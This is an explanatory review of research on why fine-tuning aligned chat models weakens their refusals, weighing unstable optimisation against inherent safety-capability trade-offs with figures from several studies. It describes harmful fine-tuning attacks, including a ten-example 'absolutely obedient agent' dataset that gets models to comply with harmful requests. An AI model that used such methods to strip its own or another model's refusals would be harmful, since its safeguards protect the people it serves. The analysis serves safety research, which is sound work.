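# Safety loss during fine-tuning: unstable optimisation or an inherent trade-off?

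## What is the disagreement about?

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making directions or help with fraud. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a school's maths exercises or a company's code. Customers do it to make the model better at their own task, but afterwards the model often refuses fewer harmful requests. This happens even in benign fine-tuning, where the new data contain no harmful content.

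Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Some attribute the loss to how people run the training, with steps too large or batches too small, and think better settings would mostly prevent it. Others think that gains in capability or helpfulness reduce safety whatever the settings. If the first explanation is right, a careful engineer can customise a model and keep its refusals while giving up little or nothing else. Under the second, somebody has to decide how much safety to give up for a given gain.

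### The finding that began the dispute

The dispute goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. Their benign data came from three public collections. Alpaca holds about 50,000 instructions with answers by an earlier OpenAI model, Dolly about 15,000 examples by employees of the software company Databricks, and LLaVA-Instruct 80,000 instructions about images. To imitate a customer who takes no safety precautions, the team first deleted the examples that contained safety-related phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly.

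They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, both before and after training. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5, the worst grade.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
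| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These runs made a single pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The damage was partial; when the same team trained on 100 deliberately harmful examples instead, the rate reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. The rate also depended on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the Alpaca-trained Llama's rate was 5.2% when scored by a program that only looked for refusal phrases.

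Later models show the effect too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These results don't show that newer models are more fragile, because Guo and colleagues used larger steps and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues had used in their main runs, and passed through the data five times. Both models are also small by current standards, so it remains unclear whether the largest models behave the same way.

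Qi and colleagues outlined much of the later argument. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier safety training, or that there might be an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not choose between the two. They also found that safety fell further when they raised the learning rate and shrank the batches, and suggested that large, unstable updates might be responsible.

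### What a training step does

Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with the answer that the model should learn to give. One illustration in the same paper asks for the three primary colours and answers red, blue and yellow. The training program works out the probability *p* that the model currently gives to that answer, and from it the loss, −log *p*. The loss is about 1.39 if *p* is 0.25, about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and zero if the model is certain of the answer. Fine-tuning looks for the weights, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the total loss small. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write the goal as

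θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> −log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>),

where θ stands for the weights, x<sub>i</sub> for a request and y<sub>i</sub> for its answer. With benign data that include no refusals, nothing in this formula rewards the model for refusing anything. The old refusals survive only so far as the new weights happen to preserve them.

To lower the loss, the program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases. It then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction to its gradient. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one step. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and four examples give it gradients of +3, +1, −2 and +2, the average gradient is +1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program subtracts 0.01 × 1 from the weight, which becomes 0.49.

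That step had a batch size of four, because the program averaged four examples before changing the weight. With a batch size of one, the first example alone would have moved the weight to 0.47, and the third alone would have moved it to 0.52, in the opposite direction from the average of all four. Small batches therefore make steps noisier, and a high learning rate magnifies every step, including the noise. Real runs usually refine this procedure. The common optimiser AdamW, which both Qi and Kim used, also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, but learning rate and batch size play the same roles as here.

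Large batches need a lot of memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this by summing the gradients from several small batches before taking one step, which acts like a step with a larger batch. An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. In the first experiment, Llama's epoch on Alpaca took roughly 390 steps with 128 examples per batch. The 100-example runs of Guo and colleagues took 25 steps, with five epochs and batches of 20.

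Experimenters then measure how the steps have affected safety and utility. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that get an answer judged unsafe, so lower is safer. The harmfulness rate above is a strict version of the ASR that counts only answers given the worst grade. Utility is performance on the task, or on the general abilities, that fine-tuning is meant to serve. A utility score means little unless the test is named. Kim and colleagues use MT-Bench, on which a judge model marks a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. Guo and colleagues use MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Easy (simple science questions).

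### When a safety loss is a trade-off

When fine-tuning a model for maths makes it better at maths and worse at refusing, it does not follow that getting better at maths made it less safe. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

| Model | Accuracy on a maths test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1% |
| A | 80% | 5% |
| B | 78% | 16% |
| C | 84% | 9% |

A, B and C are the same original model after three different fine-tuning runs. A and C are each more accurate and safer than B, so B is dominated, meaning that another model is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The original, A and C are not dominated. They form the Pareto frontier of the four models, the ones that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. Going from the original to A, or from A to C, gains accuracy and loses safety.

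A is more accurate than B and has an ASR of 5%, so B's 18-point accuracy gain did not require at least 11 of the 15 points added to its ASR. A team that had trained only B might think the gain required all 15. A model's loss of safety shows how much safety its accuracy gain required only if the model is on the frontier.

Even the 4-point gap between the original and A may not be unavoidable. Whether a trade-off is inherent depends on the frontier across all the models that any training method could produce, but experimenters see only the few that somebody has trained. A fourth run might reach 80% accuracy with an ASR of 1%. A single better model would refute the claim that a particular loss was necessary, but no number of disappointing runs can rule out a better recipe. Proving that a loss is necessary requires an argument about every possible recipe, which is why the dispute involves theorems.

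Dominated models occur in real experiments. After those 100 Alpaca examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of Guo and colleagues had an ASR of 75.4% and scored 55.0% on MMLU, 75.3% on BoolQ and 70.4% on ARC-Easy. They also trained the model on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small low-rank matrices added to it. That version had an ASR of 2.4% and scored 68.2% on MMLU, 85.8% on BoolQ and 83.7% on ARC-Easy. Both the LoRA version and the original model were better than the fully fine-tuned one on all four measures. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 6.68 on MT-Bench after training on Alpaca, while its harmfulness rate rose. In these cases, the weaker refusals were not part of a trade-off with anything these tests measure.

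It is unclear how far this result generalises. Alpaca is general instruction data, and both models already followed instructions well, so they had little to gain from it. Qi and colleagues used it as a stand-in for customers' data, and they expect that real customers may see general scores fall while performance on their own narrow task improves. A model that has improved on the customer's task is no longer dominated by the original. It should then be compared with other models fine-tuned for the same task, which requires training several of them and plotting safety against task performance.

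### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"Safety conflicts with helpfulness" can mean two things, and the literature often moves from one to the other without notice.

One question is whether training a model on a new task must make it lose some of its refusals. The new task and the harmful requests can be entirely different inputs. A single model can answer a question about primary colours correctly and refuse to explain bomb-making, and aligned models did both before anyone fine-tuned them. If learning more answers like the one about colours weakens the refusals, the cause is the weights that the two behaviours share, or the path that training takes in changing those weights.

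The other concerns the answer to a given request. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A full reply would help a worried parent and also, to some degree, a poisoner, and the model has to give both the same reply. More detail makes the reply both more useful and more risky, and this would be true even if training worked perfectly. A developer who responds by training the model to be stricter may get over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

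A yes to the second question therefore does not settle the first. Even if every answer to some hard requests gives something up, a model fine-tuned as a maths tutor could still learn algebra without forgetting how to refuse. A model could also have too little capacity to hold both a new skill and its old refusals, even if no request puts the two in conflict. The inherent tension that Qi and colleagues mention seems to belong to the second question, although their experiment bears on the first.

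### Four candidate causes

The proposed explanations come down to four.

The simplest explanation for safety loss is unstable optimisation. Large or noisy updates move the weights further than the task requires, out of the region where the model still refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues argue that poor optimisation settings, rather than inherent trade-offs, often cause the problem.

The path of training could reduce safety even when every step is small. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first updates may well avoid the directions in weight space that refusals depend on, but that the curvature of the task's loss gradually bends the path towards them. Smaller steps would not prevent this, because they would follow the same curved path more closely.

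The content of the fine-tuning data may matter, even if it looks harmless. Some benign examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would, so a step that lowers the loss on the new task raises the loss on refusals. This is called gradient conflict. If this is the cause, choosing different examples would do less damage to safety.

Last, safety and capability may conflict even at the best attainable solution. The model has then reached the frontier, and neither steadier steps nor a better path would help. Of the four possibilities, only this one makes the trade-off inherent. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) defend a position of this kind with theorems in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

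These causes can act together, and some experiments suggest that they do. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that resembled them least. This choice of data lowered the ASR to 52.7%, from 76.2% with 100 random examples, but more than half of the harmful prompts still succeeded. Training settings also matter. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 and cutting the batch size to an eighth raised the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 46.4% on the same data.

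The dispute is therefore partly about how much of the loss each cause explains. Of the 15 points that the invented model B lost, oversized steps might account for 11, and a conflict that no method can remove might account for the other 4. An engineer who corrected the settings would then recover 11 points and could easily conclude that there had never been a trade-off, even though the other 4 were still lost.

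## What happens when only the training settings change?

If unstable optimisation causes most of the safety loss, a model trained more stably on the same data should keep most of its refusals and still learn its task. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, and comparing the safety and utility of the resulting models.

Unstable optimisation has explained fine-tuning failures before. Around 2020, people fine-tuning BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, often found that one run succeeded and another failed when only the random seed differed. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2021) traced the failures to gradients that shrank almost to nothing early in training, whereas many people had blamed forgetting or small datasets. A small learning rate and many more training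 steps gave reliable results. BERT had not been trained to refuse requests, so these were failures to learn the new task rather than losses of safety.

### The sweeps

Kim and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7b-Chat, as Qi and colleagues had, and repeated the sweeps on the smaller, newer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on about 14,400 Dolly examples. The default run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch of eight examples on each of two GPUs, so each step averaged over 16 examples. Gentler settings slow learning, so the team gave those runs more epochs, up to ten in total.

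They tested safety with AdvBench and, like Qi and colleagues, searched the responses for refusal phrases. This is a crude test, but grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved in the same direction. GPT-4o also graded the MT-Bench answers.

Larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation each reduced the ASR, while MT-Bench scores stayed about the same. The effect of extra epochs depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the ASR stayed high however long training went on, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model diverging early. At a lower rate, they report that the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with extra epochs, at an MT-Bench score of about 3.9.

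They then compared the default settings with the best ones they had found, and added two models from other companies, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.

| Model | Data | ASR, default | ASR, best settings | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 4.46 | 4.89 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 4.98 | 4.67 |
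| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | not given | not given |
| Phi-3 | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | not given | not given |

When Qi and colleagues tested Llama on AdvBench before fine-tuning, it complied with none of the instructions. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for essentially all of the ASR in the first two rows. Better settings removed about 11 of the 16 points that Dolly had added and 10 of the 18 that Alpaca had added, so much of the safety loss in the default runs was avoidable. However, Kim and colleagues do not state which combination of settings produced each of their best models.

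Harder tests showed smaller improvements. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised, for example, as role-play, and the Dolly-trained Llama's ASR on it fell only from 57.5% to 48.85%. Some of that weakness may predate the fine-tuning, but the team gives no score for the untouched model on this set to check against.

The default runs also used harsher settings than the runs that began the dispute. Kim and colleagues say they used the settings of Qi and colleagues, but Qi's main runs on benign data used batches of 128, eight times as large as Kim's. Qi's Alpaca-trained Llama had an ASR of 5.2% on AdvBench, compared with 8.08% for Kim's best Alpaca run. The three-point gap means little, because the two teams' prompts and lists of refusal phrases may differ. But Qi's low ASR does suggest that the settings were already fairly gentle when Qi and colleagues first reported the loss of safety.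 The sweeps therefore explain the damage in runs with harsh settings better than they explain that original result.

### Did the models learn anything?

The claim that better settings preserve utility depends on MT-Bench scores, which are unreliable here. Kim and colleagues give two different scores for the default Dolly run, 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in another, both with an ASR of 15.96%. This 0.58 difference is larger than the 0.43 improvement of the best settings over the default. On Alpaca, the best settings scored 0.31 lower than the default. These figures are compatible with no change in utility, or a small change in either direction.

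The larger problem is that fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at MT-Bench. Kim and colleagues show the untouched model's score only as a line on a graph, but Qi and colleagues quote 6.27 for Llama-2-7b-Chat from the official leaderboard, well above the 4.46 and 4.89 measured after fine-tuning. The leaderboard score came from an older judge model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the same test also fell after training on Alpaca.

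The untouched Llama appears to have a higher MT-Bench score than every Dolly- and Alpaca-trained version in the table, and an ASR of zero. The fine-tuning brought no improvement on these measures, so the experiment can't show how much safety would be lost with a real gain in capability. MT-Bench also can't confirm that a run with gentler settings learned as much as one with harsher settings, because a model that had learned nothing from Dolly would probably have scored highest.

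WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble its harmful ones. Kim and colleagues measured how often each Dolly-trained model answered these harmless prompts, and the results support the same conclusion.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered, default | Harmless prompts answered, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 80.48% | 74.76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 88.57% | 80.00% |
| Phi-3 | 82.86% | 77.62% |

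The public test set has 210 of these prompts, so Llama's fall amounts to 12 answers, and any one of the three falls could be due to chance. But all three models moved in the same direction, so part of the improvement in ASR may come from models refusing more prompts of every kind. That doesn't mean they became stricter than they were before fine-tuning. Llama-2-7b-Chat may have refused many harmless prompts to begin with, and a run that changes it less would also preserve those refusals.

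A different dataset gives more reason for the same suspicion. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None contains harmful content, but a model trained on them goes on to obey harmful requests. In Kim's default run, these examples raised the ASR to 45.77%, and with the best settings it was 0%. That result is useful to a company that wants to block such an attack. However, the examples taught obedience, so a model that still refuses everything on AdvBench may not have learned what it was trained to do.

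### Steadier steps or less training?

A larger batch makes each step less noisy but means fewer steps per epoch. One epoch of 14,400 examples takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 56 at a batch size of 256. With AdamW, each step moves a typical weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.00002. If every step moved a weight in the same direction, it could move a total of 900 × 0.00002 = 0.018 in the first run and 56 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0011 in the second, a sixteenth as far.

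In practice, the steps partly cancel out. If their directions were random, the distance moved would grow with the square root of the number of steps. It would be 30 × 0.00002 = 0.0006 with small batches and 7.5 × 0.00002 = 0.00015, a quarter as far, with large ones. Steps from large batches point in more similar directions than steps from small ones, which narrows the gap somewhat. Still, a model trained with large batches might be safer because its steps were steadier or because it had much less training.

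The other sweeps have the same problem. Gradient accumulation over 16 batches also reduces 900 steps to 56, so the accumulation sweep largely repeats the batch-size sweep. A lower learning rate makes every step smaller, so the weights move less in total unless the run is longer.

Kim and colleagues added epochs to their gentler runs for this reason, which partly answers the objection. At a batch size of 256, ten epochs would give about 560 steps, and reaching 900 would take 16 epochs. More importantly, they used MT-Bench to check that a slow run had caught up, and a model that had barely changed would do well on that test. Loss on held-out Dolly answers would be a better check, but they do not report it.

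One of the paper's side experiments partly separates the two explanations. Gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients without changing the number of training steps, lowered the Dolly-trained Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 15.96% to 9.62%. This suggests that a few very large updates cause some of the safety loss.

Qi and colleagues provide more evidence from an experiment in which they raised the learning rate and shrank the batches. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with every combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes.

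| Batch size | Steps in the epoch | Harmfulness rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Harmfulness rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | about 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | about 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | about 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 reduced the harm by about a third. Increasing it to 128 halved the number of steps again but did not reduce the harm further.

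The run with the higher learning rate and batches of 128 had a harmfulness rate of 34.2%, against 23.6% for the run with the lower rate and batches of 16. Yet the higher-rate run could move the weights roughly a third as far, since its learning rate times its number of steps was about 0.020, against 0.063 for the other run. Its steps were no noisier either, because averaging eight times as many examples divides the noise in the gradient by about 2.8, which slightly more than cancels the 2.5-fold increase in the learning rate.

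The size of the individual steps is the most likely cause of that difference, since neither the amount of training nor the noise readily explains it. This calculation is rough because Qi and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not report how far the weights had moved. The steps in the second run may also have cancelled each other out less.

Longer training did not make the models more harmful in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. These rates should have risen if the amount of training mattered most. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted and became worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. In that case, the lower rates would not mean that the models had started refusing again.

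Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar result for a broader set of abilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions and averaged its scores on five other tests, two of them about safety. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 128, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU, but its average on the other tests fell by 33.0 points. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and its average on the other tests did not fall. The second run took eight times as many steps, so the model's weights could have moved further in total, but its learning rate was a fifth as high.

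That result goes against Kim's advice to use large batches. In a separate sweep on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Joshi and colleagues found that batches of 16 generally taught the new task at least as well as larger ones, with no extra forgetting, so long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which forgetting became severe. They think small batches helped by allowing more steps. Earlier practical advice favoured large batches. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned maths, reasoning and code better with batches of 4,000 than with batches of 128, though the two recipes used different learning-rate schedules. Large batches may mostly help people who have set the learning rate too high.

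It is also unclear whether the distance between a model's fine-tuned and original weights is a good indicator of safety loss. Kim and colleagues found that models further from their original weights tended to have a higher attack success rate. Joshi and colleagues measured the same kind of distance in several ways, but it did not distinguish runs with severe forgetting from the rest. Their tests covered general abilities as well as refusals, which may explain some of the disagreement.

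Whatever the settings, safety loss also depends on training the model on unfamiliar answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models trained on their own answers to the Dolly questions lost far less safety than models trained on Dolly's real answers. They were a little safer than before after one epoch, and slightly less safe after enough training. The training process alone therefore seems to do little damage. The settings could still be partly responsible, because a model has little to learn from its own answers and so may not take the harmful training steps.

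### When fine-tuning teaches a new skill

To find out what a model loses by getting better at a task, experimenters need a task that the original model does badly. Several recent studies have used such tasks, mostly to test whether models keep their general abilities.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on two tasks. MedCalc involves medical calculations from a patient's notes, such as a risk score for stroke, and ESCI involves judging how well a product matches a shopper's search. They selected each model for its performance on the new task, then tested it on following instructions, school maths and programming. A learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ usually worked about as well for the new task as rates several times higher, and preserved far more of the models' general abilities. When the training answers contained only a label, without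 written reasoning, the models could also be trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶ without much loss of general ability.

They offer a theorem to explain this. Let Δ be the improvement on the new task, measured as a fall in the model's loss, and let λ be the effective size of a step. Under their assumptions, the rise in the loss on earlier abilities is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Suppose, for illustration, that Δ = 1, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 2. Steps of size 0.5 allow a loss of up to 1.1, and steps of size 0.05 a loss of up to 0.2. But no step size brings the limit below 0.1, because the first term does not contain λ.

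The theorem gives an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage could be zero. It supports using small steps, but it doesn't prove that they prevent all forgetting or that some forgetting must remain. Consistent with this, small learning rates did not always eliminate forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and they sometimes left a noticeable performance gap on the new task.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison between two runs with different learning rates but the same batch size of 256. Training at 2 × 10⁻⁵ raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 11.25 to 22.08, but cut its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 73.94 to 54.42. Training at 5 × 10⁻⁶ produced a score of 21.25 on AIME, less than one point lower than at the higher rate, and 68.87 on IFEval, more than 14 points higher.

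A lower learning rate does not always give better results. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base at 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered its IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%, while one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 40.5%. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%. The lower rate also did worse on AIME 2024, scoring 28.7% after one epoch against 44.3%. This pretrained model had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so the result isn't a direct counterexample for aligned models, but it does show that a lower rate can leave a model worse at both the old ability (following instructions) and the new one (mathematical reasoning).

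A low learning rate can also reduce accuracy on the customer's task. In *DataRx* (2026), which tested task-specific fine-tuning, the higher learning rate generally gave better accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate helped a little but did not match two epochs at a higher one. People who choose settings by task performance alone will therefore tend to choose rates that do more harm outside the task. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run with the best chemistry score was 2.2 points better at chemistry than a more balanced choice but lost 7.1 points more on earlier abilities.

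Joshi and colleagues also come closest to testing this question for safety. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on chemistry, software tool use and American bar exam questions, trying learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ on the smaller model. From each sweep they chose the settings that maximised the gain on the new task plus the average change across nine earlier abilities. Two of the nine were measured by safety tests, WildGuardTest (which covers refusals) and WildJailbreak. Both score how often the model's response fits the prompt's label, so a higher score is better.

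| Model | New task | New task score | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 33.9 → 68.6 | 77.2 → 75.1 | 21.5 → 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 41.2 → 69.8 | 77.2 → 73.8 | 21.5 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bar exam | 49.7 → 73.0 | 77.2 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chemistry | 43.0 → 69.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 | 32.8 → 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool use | 61.9 → 69.4 | 79.8 → 78.2 | 32.8 → 26.6 |
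| Qwen2.5-14B | Bar exam | 56.6 → 76.5 | 79.8 → 73.5 | 32.8 → 15.2 |

The models improved on the new tasks, but all 12 safety scores fell. WildGuardTest scores dropped by only about 1.7 to 3.5 points after fine-tuning on chemistry and tool use, but by much more after fine-tuning on the bar exam. General knowledge hardly declined, and the smaller model's MMLU score stayed within 0.3 points of the original on all three tasks.

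These losses remained after a careful search, but the search was not mainly for safety. Each safety test was a ninth of the average, so a nine-point fall on WildGuardTest counted no more than a one-point gain in chemistry. A company that cared more about refusals would have chosen different settings, and might have kept more refusals with little loss in task performance.

On the bar exam, gentler settings gave up much of the improvement. The selected run on the smaller model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on average across the nine earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues allowed an average loss of no more than three points, the best ordinary run gained only 7.3. With another training method, in which the model learns from answers it has written itself, the gain was 18.5 points within the same limit. Varying only the learning rate and batch size could therefore make the trade-off between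 legal knowledge and earlier abilities look more fixed than it is.

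## Why would refusals break before other abilities do?

When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on bar exam questions, its score fell 12 points on WildGuardTest and almost not at all on MMLU. Large or noisy steps disturb the whole model, so they don't by themselves explain why refusals suffer more than general knowledge. Several teams have looked for the reason in the model's weights, often by shifting the weights and recording which abilities fail first.

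The damage is not always as one-sided as in that example. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and general knowledge suffered as well as refusals:

| Model | Measure | Original | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASR | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ASR | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
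| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Llama began 44 points above that level, but was 30 points above it after 100 examples and 3 points above it after 5,000. Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples, while its ASR rose by 56 points. Refusals broke first in both models, but Llama was also losing much of its other ability at the same time.

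### The safety basin

The usual account of this fragility comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that an aligned model's weights lie in a "safety basin", a region where the model still refuses harmful requests.

To map the basin, they took a model with weights θ, picked a random direction *d*, and tested models with weights θ + α*d* for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. They scaled *d* separately for each layer, so that α = 0.1 shifts every layer by a tenth of its own size. They did not train the shifted models. They gave each one 80 AdvBench prompts and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase.

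In four small chat models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, small shifts left the attack success rate about the same, but beyond a certain distance it jumped almost in a single step. Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed much more gradually along the same kind of path, and on two of them some shifted models did slightly better than the original.

Peng and colleagues describe the edge but don't explain it. A likely reason is that refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a model scores "I cannot" 4 points above "Here is" as the start of its reply, and each shift of 0.1 takes 2 points off that lead. At 0.1 the model still refuses, at 0.2 the two are level, and at 0.3 it complies. The ASR measures only whether the model complies, not how far the lead has shrunk. If the lead is similar for most harmful prompts, the model starts complying with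 most of them at about the same distance. On exam questions, the correct answer's lead over the alternatives varies widely, so the exam score would fall gradually.

Part of the rise comes from the test, which searches for refusal phrases and so counts nonsense as a successful attack. Llama-2 produced nonsense at α = ±0.5. However, the basin kept its shape when Peng and colleagues instead used Llama Guard 2, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe. They also found that Llama-2's text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction.

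The sample replies show why the direction matters too. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 correctly added up a company's software spending but also began a guide to spreading computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but gave a confused answer to the sum. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that refusals tend to fail first, though not always.

The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than for the 7-billion version. Its width also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Peng and colleagues averaged 100 minus the ASR over all the shifts, so a model that refuses everywhere scores 100. Removing the default system prompt from an early Mistral model cut this average from 74.1 to 20.8, with no change to the weights at the centre of the map.

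To connect the basin to fine-tuning, they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, saved the weights after each of five epochs, and marked them on the map. The model moved further from its starting point with each epoch until it was outside the basin. When they added 100 safety examples to the training data, the model stayed inside. They did not try benign data, so the experiment does not show that ordinary customisation has the same effect.

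### How far can the weights move?

Kim and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that high learning rates and small batches pull a model out of the basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly argues that one large step can cross the edge of the basin where many small steps might stay inside. This holds only if the small steps don't add up to the same overall change.

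Kim and colleagues tested whether refusals are more fragile than other abilities by plotting the loss of Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful and harmless prompts as its weights shifted. The surface for harmful prompts was narrower and steeper. They also added random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation σ between 0.001 and 0.006. At σ = 0.004 the refusals had gone, while the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of answer quality, was declining slowly. The refusal and MT-Bench scales aren't directly comparable, since a one-point fall on MT-Bench could matter a lot. Still, *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) also found that noise made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe, as did quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory.

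A basin would explain the link Kim and colleagues found between ASR and distance from the original weights, though they give no figure for the link's strength. They also found that mixing some of the original weights back into a fine-tuned model lowered its ASR and left its MT-Bench score fairly steady. This also fits the idea of a basin, but the mixing undoes some of the fine-tuning too.

How far the weights move can't fully explain the lost refusals, because fine-tuning seems to do more damage than noise for the same amount of movement. In the 25-step runs of Guo and colleagues, Llama lost most of its refusals even though a typical weight could move by at most about 25 × 0.00005 = 0.00125 (the number of steps times the learning rate). That is less than a third of the σ at which noise removed the refusals. The comparison is rough, since the models and tests differ, but the gap makes sense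 because training moves the weights in directions that change the model's answers, while random noise is spread over billions of directions, with very little in any one of them.

The safety basin may be much narrower in some directions than random shifts in the weights suggest. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in the weights of Llama-2-7B. They found the alignment direction by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version. The harmful direction was the one in which harmful fine-tuning had moved the model. The model kept refusing when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, but it soon became unsafe when they moved along the harmful one. The researchers call this a narrow safety basin and place the danger in directions at right angles to alignment.

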